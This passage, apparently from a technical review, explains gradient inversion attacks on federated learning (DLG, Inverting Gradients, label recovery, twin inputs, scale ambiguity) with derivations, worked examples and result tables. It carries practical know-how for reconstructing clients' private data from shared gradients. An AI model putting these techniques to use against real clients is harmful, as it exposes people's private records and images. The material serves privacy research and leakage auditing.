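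δ_i δ_j ‖x‖²

The loss gradient for the true class's logit has the opposite sign to that of every other class, so the true class's row of the weight gradient has a negative dot product with each of the other rows. Zhao and colleagues look for this row. If the layer's inputs are never negative, as after ReLU or a sigmoid, they only need to look for the row with negative entries.

In 1,000 runs on randomly initialised networks, the rule found the correct class every time on each of three image sets. DLG, which adjusted the label during the search, found it 89.9% of the time on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on faces. In one example with a face, fixing the label gave a similar result in 90 steps instead of 200.

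The rule needs the gradient of a single example, and even then the products can be ambiguous. With two classes, the rows are exact opposites, so the products alone don't show which class is true. Wang and colleagues found the same ambiguity with more classes, when a confident but wrong prediction rounds to exactly 1 and leaves only two non-zero rows. In their tests with hard labels on three image sets, the rule's lowest accuracy was 95.6%.

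Soft labels cause more serious errors. In the earlier mixup blend of 70% cat and 30% horse, the model predicted (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for cat, dog and horse, so the error signal was (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1). Only dog's entry differs in sign from all the others, so the product rule returns dog, which has no share in the label.

Label smoothing can cause the same problem. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, a wrong class gets a negative entry whenever the model gives it a probability below 0.0001, and the true class gets a positive entry once its probability exceeds 0.9001. A well-trained model often crosses both thresholds. Even when the rule finds the main class, it returns a hard label, so the observer searches with the wrong label.

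### True, fixed and adjusted labels compared

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. They blended one pair of images for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and smoothed the labels of three images per class by random factors of up to 0.5. They repeated every experiment 10 times.

The table gives the PSNR in decibels for four ways of handling the label. The observer either knows the true label, fixes the hard label from Zhao and colleagues' rule, or adjusts a random soft label along with the image. In the last column, the observer also adjusts the label, but starts from an accurate one that Wang and colleagues recovered by searching for a single number. Squared and cosine are two measures of the distance between gradients, and cosine ignores their length.

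| Label type | Distance | Network | True label | Fixed hard label | Adjusted from random | Adjusted from recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Squared | Untrained | 28.27 | 10.70 | 24.26 | 27.81 |
| Mixup | Squared | Trained | 19.28 | 9.34 | 16.93 | 17.30 |
| Mixup | Cosine | Untrained | 25.76 | 23.01 | 26.45 | 26.51 |
| Mixup | Cosine | Trained | 24.56 | 15.51 | 22.71 | 24.84 |
| Smoothed | Squared | Untrained | 21.33 | 10.64 | 18.98 | 21.00 |
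| Smoothed | Squared | Trained | 11.70 | 8.72 | 11.86 | 11.47 |
| Smoothed | Cosine | Untrained | 23.13 | 22.89 | 24.09 | 24.26 |
| Smoothed | Cosine | Trained | 18.99 | 17.40 | 18.56 | 20.42 |

The fixed hard label gave the lowest score in every row. Its gap from the true label was largest with squared distance and mixup on an untrained network, where it scored 17.57 dB lower, while adjusting a random label scored only 4.01 dB lower. With cosine distance and smoothed labels on an untrained network, the hard label scored just 0.24 dB below the true label.

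Surprisingly, adjusting the label during the search sometimes worked better than fixing it at its known value. When the label started out random, this happened in three of the eight rows, though one of the differences was only 0.16 dB. When it started at the recovered label, this happened in all four rows with cosine distance and in none with squared distance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a peculiarity of cosine distance. A plausible explanation is that an adjustable label gives the search more ways around poor local minima, but their experiment doesn't test this.

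Knowing the labels can help much more with batches. Bouros and Liavas, who also used cosine distance, recovered the features that enter the first fully connected layer of a large image classifier. For one of their methods, knowing the labels raised the average cosine similarity to the true features from 0.922 to 0.998 with 16 images, and from 0.614 to 0.957 with 256. Another method did slightly worse at 16 images with known labels (0.751) than without them (0.776).

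For a single example, the best choice depends on the layer and the client's labels. If the output layer has a bias, the formula y = p(x) − δ gives the exact label, which the observer can hold constant. Without a bias, the sign rule is a good first step if the client uses hard labels. If the client may use smoothing or mixup, the observer should adjust a soft label along with the dummy input, preferably starting from a recovered label. A leakage test that holds a hard label constant against such a client may fail for that reason, which would be poor evidence that the data is safe.

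## Matching the gradients: loss, derivatives and optimiser

To improve the starting dummy input and soft label, the observer needs a measure of how far the dummy gradient is from the true one, and the derivatives of that measure.

### The algorithm for one layer

Take a softmax output layer with weights W and bias b. The observer has the true weight gradient G and the true bias gradient g, and starts from a dummy input x′ and a label vector v. DLG then runs as follows:

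1. Compute the scores z′ = Wx′ + b, the prediction p′ = softmax(z′) and the dummy soft label y′ = softmax(v).
2. Compute the dummy error signal δ′ = p′ − y′. The dummy weight gradient is δ′x′ᵀ and the dummy bias gradient is δ′.
3. Subtract the true gradient from the dummy gradient, square every entry and add them up. This gives the matching loss, D = ‖δ′x′ᵀ − G‖² + ‖δ′ − g‖².
4. Compute the derivatives of D with respect to x′ and v.
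5. Update both: x′ ← x′ − η ∂D/∂x′ and v ← v − η ∂D/∂v. Here η is the observer's own step size, not the client's learning rate, and the weights and bias stay fixed.
6. Return to step 1, unless the stopping rule applies.

Zhu and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps, 1,200 for images and 100 for text. Wei and colleagues also stop when the distance between the gradients falls below a threshold, and suggest 0.0001 as a good general value. How close a match this is depends on the size of the true gradient. In the three-class example the true gradient has length 1.94, so a distance of 0.0001 is a very close match. If a confident model produced a true gradient of length 0.0001, a dummy gradient of zero would also be 0.0001 away from it, whatever the dummy input.

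### The derivatives and why they are second derivatives

Let E = δ′x′ᵀ − G be the error in the weight gradient and e = δ′ − g the error in the bias gradient. The derivative of D with respect to δ′, with x′ held still, is

r = 2(Ex′ + e)

The two derivatives that the observer needs are then

∂D/∂x′ = 2Eᵀδ′ + WᵀJ(p′)r

∂D/∂v = −J(y′)r

J(p) is the matrix of softmax slopes. Multiplying it by r gives a vector whose entry k is p_k(r_k − Σ p_i r_i).

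The derivative with respect to the dummy input has two terms. The first arises because the input multiplies δ′ in the outer product, and the second because the input changes the prediction and therefore δ′. The label vector affects only δ′, and the derivative with respect to it has a minus sign because δ′ is the prediction minus the label.

A gradient is a first derivative of the training loss. To reduce D, the observer must know how that gradient changes with the dummy input, which is a second derivative. In the formulas above, J(p′) is the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores.

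A person can write out these derivatives by hand for one layer, but software computes them for a deep network. Zhu and colleagues' published code has PyTorch, a machine-learning library, record how it computed the dummy gradient so that it can then differentiate through that calculation. According to *Inverting Gradients*, each step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step.

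### One update in numbers

In the three-class example, the layer's scores are its two inputs followed by 0. The private input is (1, 2) and the private label is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Suppose the observer starts from the dummy input (0.5, 0.5) and v = (0, 0, 0), which gives a uniform dummy label.

The prediction is about (0.384, 0.384, 0.233), so the dummy error signal is (0.050, 0.050, −0.101). The true one is (−0.555, 0.565, −0.010). The matching loss is about 3.78, of which 3.14 comes from the weights and 0.64 from the bias. The formulas give r ≈ (2.93, −2.68, −0.25), and so

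∂D/∂x′ ≈ (0.01, 0.01) + (1.11, −1.04) ≈ (1.12, −1.03)

∂D/∂v ≈ (−0.98, 0.89, 0.08)

The observer takes a step of size 0.1 against these derivatives, then repeats the procedure.

| Quantity | Start | After 1 step | After 5 steps | Private value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Second input | 0.5 | 0.603 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Label, class 1 | 0.333 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| Label, class 2 | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
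| Label, class 3 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Matching loss | 3.78 | 3.38 | 1.56 | 0 |

All three label entries and the second input move towards their private values, but the first input moves away from its own. The true error signal is negative for class 1, which means the client's model gave class 1 too little probability. The observer can imitate this by raising the label for class 1 or lowering the predicted probability of class 1, and the first step does both. In this layer, lowering the first input lowers the score for class 1.

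The first dummy input stops falling at about 0.16, around the fifth step. By then the dummy error signal resembles the true one, so the first term in ∂D/∂x′ has changed from 0.01 to about −0.70. It cancels the second term, which has shrunk to about 0.70, and from the next step the first dummy input rises. A falling matching loss therefore doesn't mean every entry of the dummy input is getting closer to its private value.

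If the search keeps lowering the loss from here, the only stationary point it can reach is the exact match. Wherever the label derivatives are all zero, r must also be zero, because the entries of y′ are positive and those of r sum to 0. The input derivative then reduces to 2Eᵀδ′, which is zero only at the exact match, or where δ′ = 0 and the dot product of x and x′ is −1. The second case is a saddle point with a loss of 3.77, and the first step already took the loss below that. The search can still stall if the label vector moves far towards a wrong hard label, where the softmax derivatives approach zero. This argument holds only for a single layer with a bias and the gradients of one example.

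### What DLG achieved, and where it failed

Zhu and colleagues tested single images of handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces on networks with random weights. To suit the attack, they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth function, and removed strides, which make a convolutional filter skip positions. The mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four image sets, with pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method that used a generative adversarial network.

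Zhu and colleagues describe their results as almost identical to the originals. Their example images support that description better than the error bound of 0.03 does, because an error that large still allows a typical pixel to be wrong by 0.17. It is also unclear which network produced the results. They name ResNet-56, a deep network, but *Inverting Gradients* describes a four-layer one and reports that Zhu and colleagues gave no tangible results for deeper networks.

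"Deep Leakage from Gradients" also tested the attack on BERT, a language model, using three sentences from a conference website. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so the attack adjusted the numerical vectors that represent words and then looked up the word nearest to each vector. It recovered the main content of the sentences, with a few mismatches.

*Inverting Gradients* compared DLG's combination of squared distance and L-BFGS with its own combination of cosine distance, Adam and a smoothness penalty. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels over 100 CIFAR-10 images. LeNet is the small, smooth network from the earlier attacks.

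| Network | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| LeNet, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older combination is useless on the trained ResNet, but on the untrained LeNet it beats the newer one by 28 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error several hundred times smaller. An observer attacking a single smooth layer should therefore try it first.

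Since both the distance and the optimiser changed, this table can't show which mattered. A smaller test in the same paper's appendix, on ten images and a trained ResNet-18, changed one part at a time. The full method scored 20.12 decibels. Replacing Adam with L-BFGS cut the score to 5.13, and replacing cosine distance with squared distance cut it to 15.13. Removing the smoothness penalty barely changed it, to 19.96. Much of DLG's trouble with realistic networks seems to come from its optimiser.

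### Squared or cosine distance

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two gradients:

1 − ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the whole dummy and true gradients, each written as one vector. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

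Squared distance and cosine distance can change by very different amounts in the same step. In the worked example, the first update lowered the squared distance by only 11%, from 3.78 to 3.38, but lowered the cosine distance from 0.99 to 0.43. The squared distance stayed high mostly because the dummy gradient was still only about a tenth as long as the true one.

*Inverting Gradients* justifies ignoring length on the grounds that it only reflects how well the model already fits the example, while the direction carries information about the example itself. That is reasonable for a deep network with a known label. For a single softmax layer with an unknown label, length matters more. If the dummy gradient is c times the true one, with c positive, the cosine distance is zero. In a layer with a bias, this still forces x′ = x, but the label becomes

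y′ = p(x) − cδ

In the example, c = 0.5 gives the label (0.522, 0.383, 0.095) instead of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Any c up to about 1.18 gives a valid label and a perfect cosine match. An observer who uses cosine distance should therefore discard the label found by the search and compute y = p(x) − δ once the input has converged. If the layer has no bias, ignoring the gradient's length can also affect the recovered input.

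*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov et al., 2021) shows what squared distance and cosine distance each assume. Minimising squared distance finds the most probable input if the client added Gaussian noise to the gradient and every input was equally likely beforehand. Cosine distance corresponds to a different kind of noise, on gradients of limited length, such as clipped gradients. Using cosine distance makes sense for a single example because clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, which preserves its direction. A squared-distance search would try to match the wrong length.

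In *TabLeak*, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022) ran the most relevant test for fully connected networks. They attacked census records on an untrained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, giving each attack the true labels and using Adam throughout. With eight records per batch, cosine distance recovered 91.1% of the entries and squared distance 61.2%, while guessing from each column's typical values got 53.9% right. Cosine distance was clearly better, but they did not test squared distance with L-BFGS, its usual optimiser.

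Wei and colleagues kept L-BFGS for squared distance in their tests on personal and medical records. The cosine attack recovered 78% of the breast cancer records, compared with DLG's 35%, but its mean squared error on the census records was about 15 times larger than DLG's. Neither distance is reliably better for tabular data, so a leakage test should include both.

### L-BFGS or Adam

Plain gradient descent uses only the current slope. L-BFGS also stores how the slope changed over recent steps, and uses this to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose a better step. Near a smooth minimum it can converge quickly. Adam keeps running averages of each derivative and of its square, and uses them to give each variable its own step size. It needs more steps than L-BFGS but depends less on the loss being smooth.

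*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) allowed L-BFGS attacks 300 iterations on face images and 1,200 on ImageNet, but allowed Adam attacks 8,000 and 24,000. These counts exaggerate the difference in effort, because one L-BFGS iteration can contain several smaller ones (Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 20). *Inverting Gradients* reports that its method took significantly less time than L-BFGS in the comparison above, where L-BFGS had several restarts.

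*Inverting Gradients* also passes only the sign of each derivative to Adam. In the worked example, this would turn (1.12, −1.03) into (1, −1). The idea comes from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a classifier, and the paper found that it helped only slightly. Adam's averaging still allows steps of different sizes, so the search can reach precise values.

Numerical precision can also determine whether the attack works. Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a network that locates objects in images, and found that the matching loss varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding hid these changes. In single precision the attack produced a uniform image, while in double precision it recovered faint but visible structure. A tester who gets a uniform image should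 repeat the attack in double precision before concluding that nothing leaks.

### Smooth activations or ReLU

A single softmax layer is smooth, but a network with hidden layers may not be. With ReLU, a hidden unit's error signal jumps from zero to whatever value the later layers pass back when the unit's score becomes positive. The dummy gradient and the matching loss jump too. The derivatives on either side don't reflect the jump, so a curvature estimate built from them can be badly wrong. With a sigmoid or tanh, the error signal, dummy gradient and loss all change gradually.

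Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing ReLU. Chen and Campbell used tanh in all their convolutional networks and expected their method to work with other smooth, invertible activations. They saw non-smooth functions as a difficulty for the optimiser rather than for their framework.

Inactive ReLU units contribute no gradient, which removes information about the input but does not always prevent recognisable reconstructions. *Inverting Gradients* recovered recognisable photographs from ResNets with ReLU, so Wei and colleagues' claim that ReLU prevents full reconstruction is too strong as a general rule. Bouros and Liavas ran the cosine attack on a trained three-layer fully connected network, with batches of 16 small photographs. On one image set, the attack's average error on a perceptual scale (lower is better) was 0.469 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, which lets a small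 part of each negative value through. On CIFAR-10 the errors were much closer, at 0.206 and 0.153. On the first image set, the second layer had at most ten active units under ReLU, so the effect seems to depend on how many units stay active.

### One layer or the whole network

DLG matches the gradients of every trainable weight. An observer who only wants the input to one fully connected layer could match that layer's gradient alone. If the model is a single output layer, the two approaches are the same.

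If the target is the first layer of a deeper network, matching the gradients of all layers is usually better. The observer has to run the later layers anyway to compute the first layer's error signal, and their gradients add equations for little extra computation. Vero and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 32 records per batch, the cosine attack scored 55.3% on a model with no hidden layer, 66.6% with two hidden layers of 100 units, and 89.2% with three layers of 400. Guessing would have scored 58.0%. The model with no hidden layer sorts records into two classes, so its gradient has about one number per input feature, however many records the client averaged.

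If the fully connected layers come after many convolutional ones, matching only the fully connected layers' gradients can work better. Bouros and Liavas treat the fully connected part of a large image classifier as a separate model. They match its gradients to recover the features that enter it, then reconstruct the image in a second stage. They argue that matching the whole network's gradients is especially difficult for deep models and high-resolution images.

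Whatever the observer includes, layers with large gradients dominate both the squared distance summed over the network and the cosine distance. Valadi and colleagues therefore sometimes gave layers different weights, which they tuned for each attack.

### Priors and the data they suit

A prior is an extra term in the loss that favours inputs which look plausible. The most common one for images is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

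D + λ Σ |x_i − x_j|, summed over neighbouring pixels i and j

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbouring pixels differ greatly in noise, while most photographs have large smooth areas, so the penalty steers the search towards inputs that look like photographs. It helps most when many inputs match the gradient about equally well.

When the gradient is exact and only one input matches it, the penalty makes the recovered input slightly less accurate. At the private input, the slope of D is zero but the slope of the penalty generally isn't, so the minimum of the combined loss is elsewhere. In the worked example, total variation would pull the dummy input (1, 2) towards two equal values. An observer can avoid this by reducing λ to zero for the last steps.

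The penalty has no justification for tabular data. There is no reason to expect adjacent columns, such as age and income, to have similar values, and reordering the columns would change the penalty without changing the data. Vero and colleagues removed it from the image attacks before testing them on census records.

Neural networks usually receive a category, such as marital status, as a group of numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. To suit this format, Vero and colleagues constrained each group by applying softmax to it, as DLG does for the label. At a batch size of 16, with known labels, their attack recovered 89.9% of the entries with this constraint and 79.0% without it. For the features inside a network, Bouros and Liavas instead favour values that are mostly zero and never negative, which is typical after ReLU.

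Wei and colleagues add a penalty on the gap between the prediction and the label to stabilise the search. This favours inputs the model already classifies correctly. In the worked example, the model is wrong about the private input, with a squared gap of 0.63, so the penalty would push the search away from that input.

### What recent attacks keep and replace

In their review *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure as recovering the label, choosing a starting input, and then repeatedly reducing a gradient distance plus a prior. They explain that the label comes first because adjusting it together with the input is difficult.

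Bouros and Liavas still optimise the label and input jointly in their 2026 attack. They also keep cosine distance and, for images, total variation. They add a constraint from the fully connected layers, whose weight gradients restrict where the inputs can lie.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks image models that clients adapt with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves most of the original weights fixed. The attack matches only the gradients that clients share, again by cosine similarity. It adjusts the input and weights of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels directly, so every dummy input is an image that the generator can produce.

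| Attack | Distance | Label | Prior or constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | Squared | Adjusted with the input | None |
| *Inverting Gradients*, 2020 | Cosine | Known | Total variation, valid pixel range |
| Vero and colleagues, 2022 | Cosine | Recovered first | Softmax for each category |
| Valadi and colleagues, 2025 | Cosine | Known | Total variation, activation statistics |
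| Bouros and Liavas, 2026 | Cosine | Adjusted with the input | Total variation, limits from layer gradients |
| *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, 2026 | Cosine | Held fixed | Image generator |

Two other recent attacks replace gradient matching itself. *TIGER*, which targets language models, measures how far candidate inputs lie from the spaces that the gradients of several layers allow. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* can also use its generative model's output as the finished reconstruction, with no further search. To train that model, the attacker must first collect pairs of inputs and gradients, for instance by feeding data to one client and intercepting what it shares.

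## When a perfect match returns the wrong input

A different input and label may give the same gradient as the private ones, so the matching loss can be zero even when the recovered input is wrong. In a fully connected layer, this happens mainly when there is no bias, because the observer may then learn only the input's direction, and inputs of many different lengths can match exactly. If the layer has a bias, a perfect match from a single example is almost always the private input.

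### With a bias, only one input fits

The clearest proof that an exact gradient match can identify the input comes from research on the opposite problem, data forging. In data forging, a model's owner replaces examples in the training record with different ones that give nearly the same gradient, in order to deny having used the originals. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, proved that a forger cannot match the gradient exactly for a single example with a hard label in a fully connected network with biases. In that setting, an observer who finds an input that matches the gradient exactly has therefore found the original.

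The proof is short. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) give the same gradients in a layer with a bias. The bias gradients are the error signals themselves, so δ′ = δ. The weight gradients are then

δx′ᵀ = δxᵀ

and any row where δ_r is not zero gives x′ = x. (The bias ratio is the same argument written as a formula.) If this is a softmax output layer, equal inputs also give equal predictions, so p − y′ = p − y and the labels are equal too.

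The last step assumes that both labels sum to 1, but Suliman and colleagues also cover labels that don't. If the entries of y sum to v, the error signal is vp − y, so adding any multiple of p to the label leaves the gradient unchanged. In the three-class example, the label (1.045, 0.765, 0.190), which sums to 2, gives the same gradient as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A dummy label produced by a softmax avoids this because it always sums to 1. An observer who adjusts the label entries freely has to constrain their sum separately.

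The lemma about inputs also requires δ to be non-zero, a condition that Suliman and colleagues don't state. If δ is zero, any input x′ with the label p(x′) is a perfect match. In a ReLU network, every unit in the first layer may also be inactive, and then all inputs that leave those units inactive give the same gradient if they share a label. The non-zero conditions in *Inverting Gradients* rule out these cases.

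A real search stops at a small loss rather than at zero. Let E_W and E_b be the lengths of the remaining errors in the weight gradient and the bias gradient. Rearranging the two gradient equations gives

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ (E_W + ‖x′‖ E_b) / ‖δ‖

The observer can compute everything on the right without knowing x, and so can calculate the farthest the result could be from the private input. The bound gets looser as ‖δ‖ gets smaller. In the example, ‖δ‖ is about 0.79, and a gradient distance of 0.0001 puts the dummy input within about 0.0003 of the private one.

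### Without a bias, the scale is free

Remove the bias, and the observer sees only δxᵀ. Multiplying the input by a number c and dividing the error signal by c leaves this product unchanged:

(δ/c)(cx)ᵀ = δxᵀ

To produce the error signal δ/c at the input cx, the label has to be

y′ = p(cx) − (p − y)/c

Here p is the prediction for the private input and p(cx) is the prediction for the scaled one. The entries of y′ always sum to 1, because the entries of p(cx) sum to 1 and those of p − y sum to 0. So the scaled input is a perfect match whenever y′ has no negative entry, which creates the scale ambiguity.

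The table applies the formula to the three-class layer with its bias removed. The private input is (1, 2) and the private label is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| c | Input | Label that gives the same gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9, 1.8) | (0.876, 0.008, 0.116) |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 1.2 | (1.2, 2.4) | (0.679, 0.247, 0.073) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (0.395, 0.584, 0.021) |
| 5 | (5, 10) | (0.118, 0.880, 0.002) |

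For c = 1.2, the error signal is about (−0.4627, 0.4710, −0.0083). Multiplying its first entry by the input (1.2, 2.4) gives (−0.5553, −1.1105), the first row of the true gradient. The other rows match as well. Every c from about 0.892 upwards gives a valid label, so the matching loss is zero for infinitely many inputs along a line. In the table, the most likely class is also wrong from c = 2 onwards.

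If δ′x′ᵀ = δxᵀ and neither side is zero, x′ must be a multiple of x. The observer therefore knows the input up to a scale factor. A recovered photograph often shows the right picture with the wrong contrast, which is still a serious leak. In a recovered medical record, every value is off by the same factor.

If every entry of the private label is positive, as with label smoothing, the ambiguity is unavoidable. A small enough change in c keeps every entry positive and the label valid, so there is always a range of perfect matches around the true one.

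Cosine distance makes the problem worse because it also ignores the gradient's length. The label then only has to make the dummy error signal point along the same line as δ. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the label p(cx) − sδ is valid for any c if s is close enough to zero. If s also has the same sign as c, the cosine distance is zero, so every non-zero multiple of the private input can match perfectly. An observer attacking an unbiased layer with a soft label should at least finish the search with squared distance.

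A layer with a bias can also be ambiguous if the observer doesn't see the bias gradient. If a client freezes the bias of a single output layer and shares only the weight gradient, the same formula applies, with the frozen bias included in both predictions.

### The ambiguity in a whole ReLU network

In a deep ReLU network without biases, the gradients of the earlier layers don't reveal that the input has the wrong scale, though in other networks they could. ReLU preserves positive scaling, since max(cz, 0) = c max(z, 0) for c > 0. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) applies this property layer by layer to show that multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by c also multiplies its output by c. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that the same holds for most feedforward networks with leaky ReLU and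 no biases.

The gradients follow from this in three steps:

1. Every layer's input grows by the factor c, and the same units stay active.
2. With the label y′ above, the error signal at the output is δ/c. Passing it back through the network only multiplies it by weights and ReLU slopes, none of which has changed, so every earlier error signal also shrinks by the factor c.
3. Each layer's weight gradient is its error signal times its input, and the two factors cancel.

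The two-layer example from earlier shows the cancellation. The private input (3, 1) produced the hidden values (1, 2), and the first row of the first layer's gradient was (−1.666, −0.555). Scaling the input to (3.6, 1.2) changes the hidden values to (1.2, 2.4) and the first error signal to −0.4627. Multiplying that error signal by (3.6, 1.2) gives the same first row, (−1.666, −0.555).

Negative values of c no longer work in general, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Sigmoid and tanh networks generally do not have this ambiguity, since scaling their inputs does not simply scale their hidden values. In a fully connected network, one layer with a bias is enough to remove the ambiguity if the non-zero conditions in *Inverting Gradients* hold.

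Chen and Campbell state that the input to a fully connected layer is uniquely determined even without a bias. Their formula is correct, but it needs the derivative that the next layer passes back, which the observer doesn't have at the output layer of a network without biases.

### If the dummy label must be hard

An observer who knows that the client uses hard labels can reject most of these solutions. With three or more classes, usually only the private input remains.

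To see why, suppose the true class is t. The dummy label must have the same class, because δ has exactly one negative entry and at least two positive ones, and no rescaling can move the lone negative entry elsewhere. For every wrong class k, the formula for y′ then requires

c p_k(cx) = p_k(x)

Dividing this equation for class k by the one for another wrong class j leaves

exp(c(z_k − z_j)) = exp(z_k − z_j)

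If the two scores differ, c must be 1. The exception is a model that gives all the wrong classes exactly the same score, which is unlikely with many classes.

With two classes there is only one wrong class, so there is nothing to divide by. Let m be the margin, the true class's score minus the other's. The condition becomes

cm / (1 + e^(cm)) = m / (1 + e^m)

The function m/(1 + e^m) rises until m is about 1.28 and then falls, so most positive margins give the same value as one other margin. Zhu and Blaschko call the input with that other margin twin data. This is why the one-input layer in the discussion of starting points had perfect matches at both 0.5 and 2.51.

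| Margin of private input | Probability of true class | Margin of twin | Twin's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 2.509 | 5.02 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.597 | 1.597 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.069 | 0.014 |

If the model misclassifies the private input, the margin is negative, so the input has no twin. If the model classifies it correctly and with confidence, the twin is very faint. At a margin of 5, the twin is about 72 times smaller than the private input.

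Zhu and Blaschko also found these twins in deeper ReLU networks. In these networks, multiplying each layer's weights by their gradients and adding up the products gives the same total for every layer, −m/(1 + e^m). The observer can compute this total and solve for the margin m, which has at most two possible values. To confirm that gradient matching can return the wrong input, they started DLG from a twin with a little noise added, and it converged to the twin.

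They argue that twins help explain why DLG is so sensitive to its starting point, and why Wei and colleagues did well when they started from a real image of the right class. A faint random start produces a prediction close to the twin's, while a same-class image is closer to the private input. This explanation is plausible for two classes, but Wei and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. With that many classes, a hard-labelled input generally has no twin, so most of the sensitivity in those tests must have another cause.

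In a single two-class layer, the input −x with the opposite hard label also always gives the same gradient as x, because reversing the signs of the scores swaps the two probabilities. Knowing that the inputs are never negative rules out −x, but standardised tabular data usually contains negative values.

### If the true label is hard but the dummy label is soft

Even when the client's label is hard, a continuum of dummy inputs can match the gradient because DLG's dummy label is soft. Suppose the private input to the unbiased three-class layer is (0.1, 0.2), which gives the scores (0.1, 0.2, 0), and the private label is (1, 0, 0). Doubling the input to (0.2, 0.4) and using the label (0.663, 0.218, 0.119) gives the same gradient. Multiplying the private input by −3 and using the label (0.101, 0.362, 0.537) does too.

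A simple test predicts when this happens near the private input. Let z̄ be the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities:

z̄ = Σ p_i z_i

For a class k with a label of 0, the derivative of y′_k with respect to c at c = 1 is p_k(1 + z_k − z̄). Increasing c slightly makes y′_k positive if z_k is above z̄ − 1 and negative if z_k is below it. Decreasing c does the opposite. If z_k is on the same side of z̄ − 1 for all the zero-label classes, the observer can move c in one direction and keep the label valid. If some are above and some below, every small change in c makes some entry negative.

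The table shows three private inputs to the same layer, all with the hard label (1, 0, 0).

| Private input | Scores | z̄ − 1 | Wrong classes | Positive c that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0) | −0.89 | Both above | 1 to about 20.4 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 0) | 0.58 | One on each side | Only 1 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 1, 0) | 3.90 | Both below | About 0.057 to 1 |

When the scores are small, as is common in untrained networks, an input that is too large can match the gradients perfectly. An input that is too small can also match if the prediction is confident and correct. For example, halving the input (5, 1) and using the label (0.870, 0.075, 0.054) gives a perfect match. The input can therefore be just as ambiguous with a trained model as with an untrained one.

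In the first and third rows, the private input is at the end of the range, where the label is exactly (1, 0, 0). A softmax dummy label can't reach that point, so every perfect match the search can reach gives the wrong input. An observer who suspects a hard label should round the dummy soft label to the nearest hard one, hold the result constant and continue the search.

### Finding the scale from the label's pattern

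For soft labels, Wang and colleagues reduced the whole problem to finding one number. They take a row g_r of the last layer's weight gradient, which is (p_r − y_r)xᵀ, and write the input as a multiple of it:

x′ = λ g_r

The correct λ is 1/(p_r − y_r). For any guess at λ, the observer runs x′ through the layer to get a prediction. Each row of the gradient is a multiple of g_r. Dividing the coefficients by λ gives the error signal, which the observer subtracts from the prediction to get a label. In the worked example with the smoothed label, row 2 is (0.5652, 1.1305) and the correct λ is about 1.769. Every λ from about 1.578 upwards gives a valid label, so the input's scale is still ambiguous.

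Wang and colleagues choose between these labels by assuming that the true label has the pattern produced by label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same value. They look for the λ that minimises the variance of all the entries except the largest. In the worked example, the wrong classes have 0.1 each at the correct scale, so the variance is zero. At c = 1.2 they have 0.247 and 0.073, and the variance is about 0.0076. For mixup, they leave out the two largest entries instead. The observer doesn't need to know the smoothing factor or the mixing proportion.

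With 100 classes, label smoothing requires 99 entries to be equal, which gives 98 equations for a single unknown, so a false solution is unlikely. With few classes, the pattern constrains the solution much less. With mixup and three classes, only one entry remains after the two largest, and the variance of one number is always zero, so this loss can't determine the scale.

The search first runs L-BFGS from λ = 1 and then from λ = −1. In untrained networks, the first minimum it finds is usually the right one. In one trained ResNet-18, however, the loss had a false minimum at about 2.24, while the correct value was 4.27. If L-BFGS fails, the search switches to particle swarm optimisation, which moves 200 trial values at once and needs no derivatives.

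### How often the search succeeds

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, or 1,000 pairs of images for mixup, from each of three image sets. They drew the smoothing factor at random between 0 and 0.5 for each image, and the mixing proportion between 0 and 1 for each pair. The table gives the percentage of labels recovered.

| Label type | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-17 | ImageNet |
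|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed | 99.2 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Mixup | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
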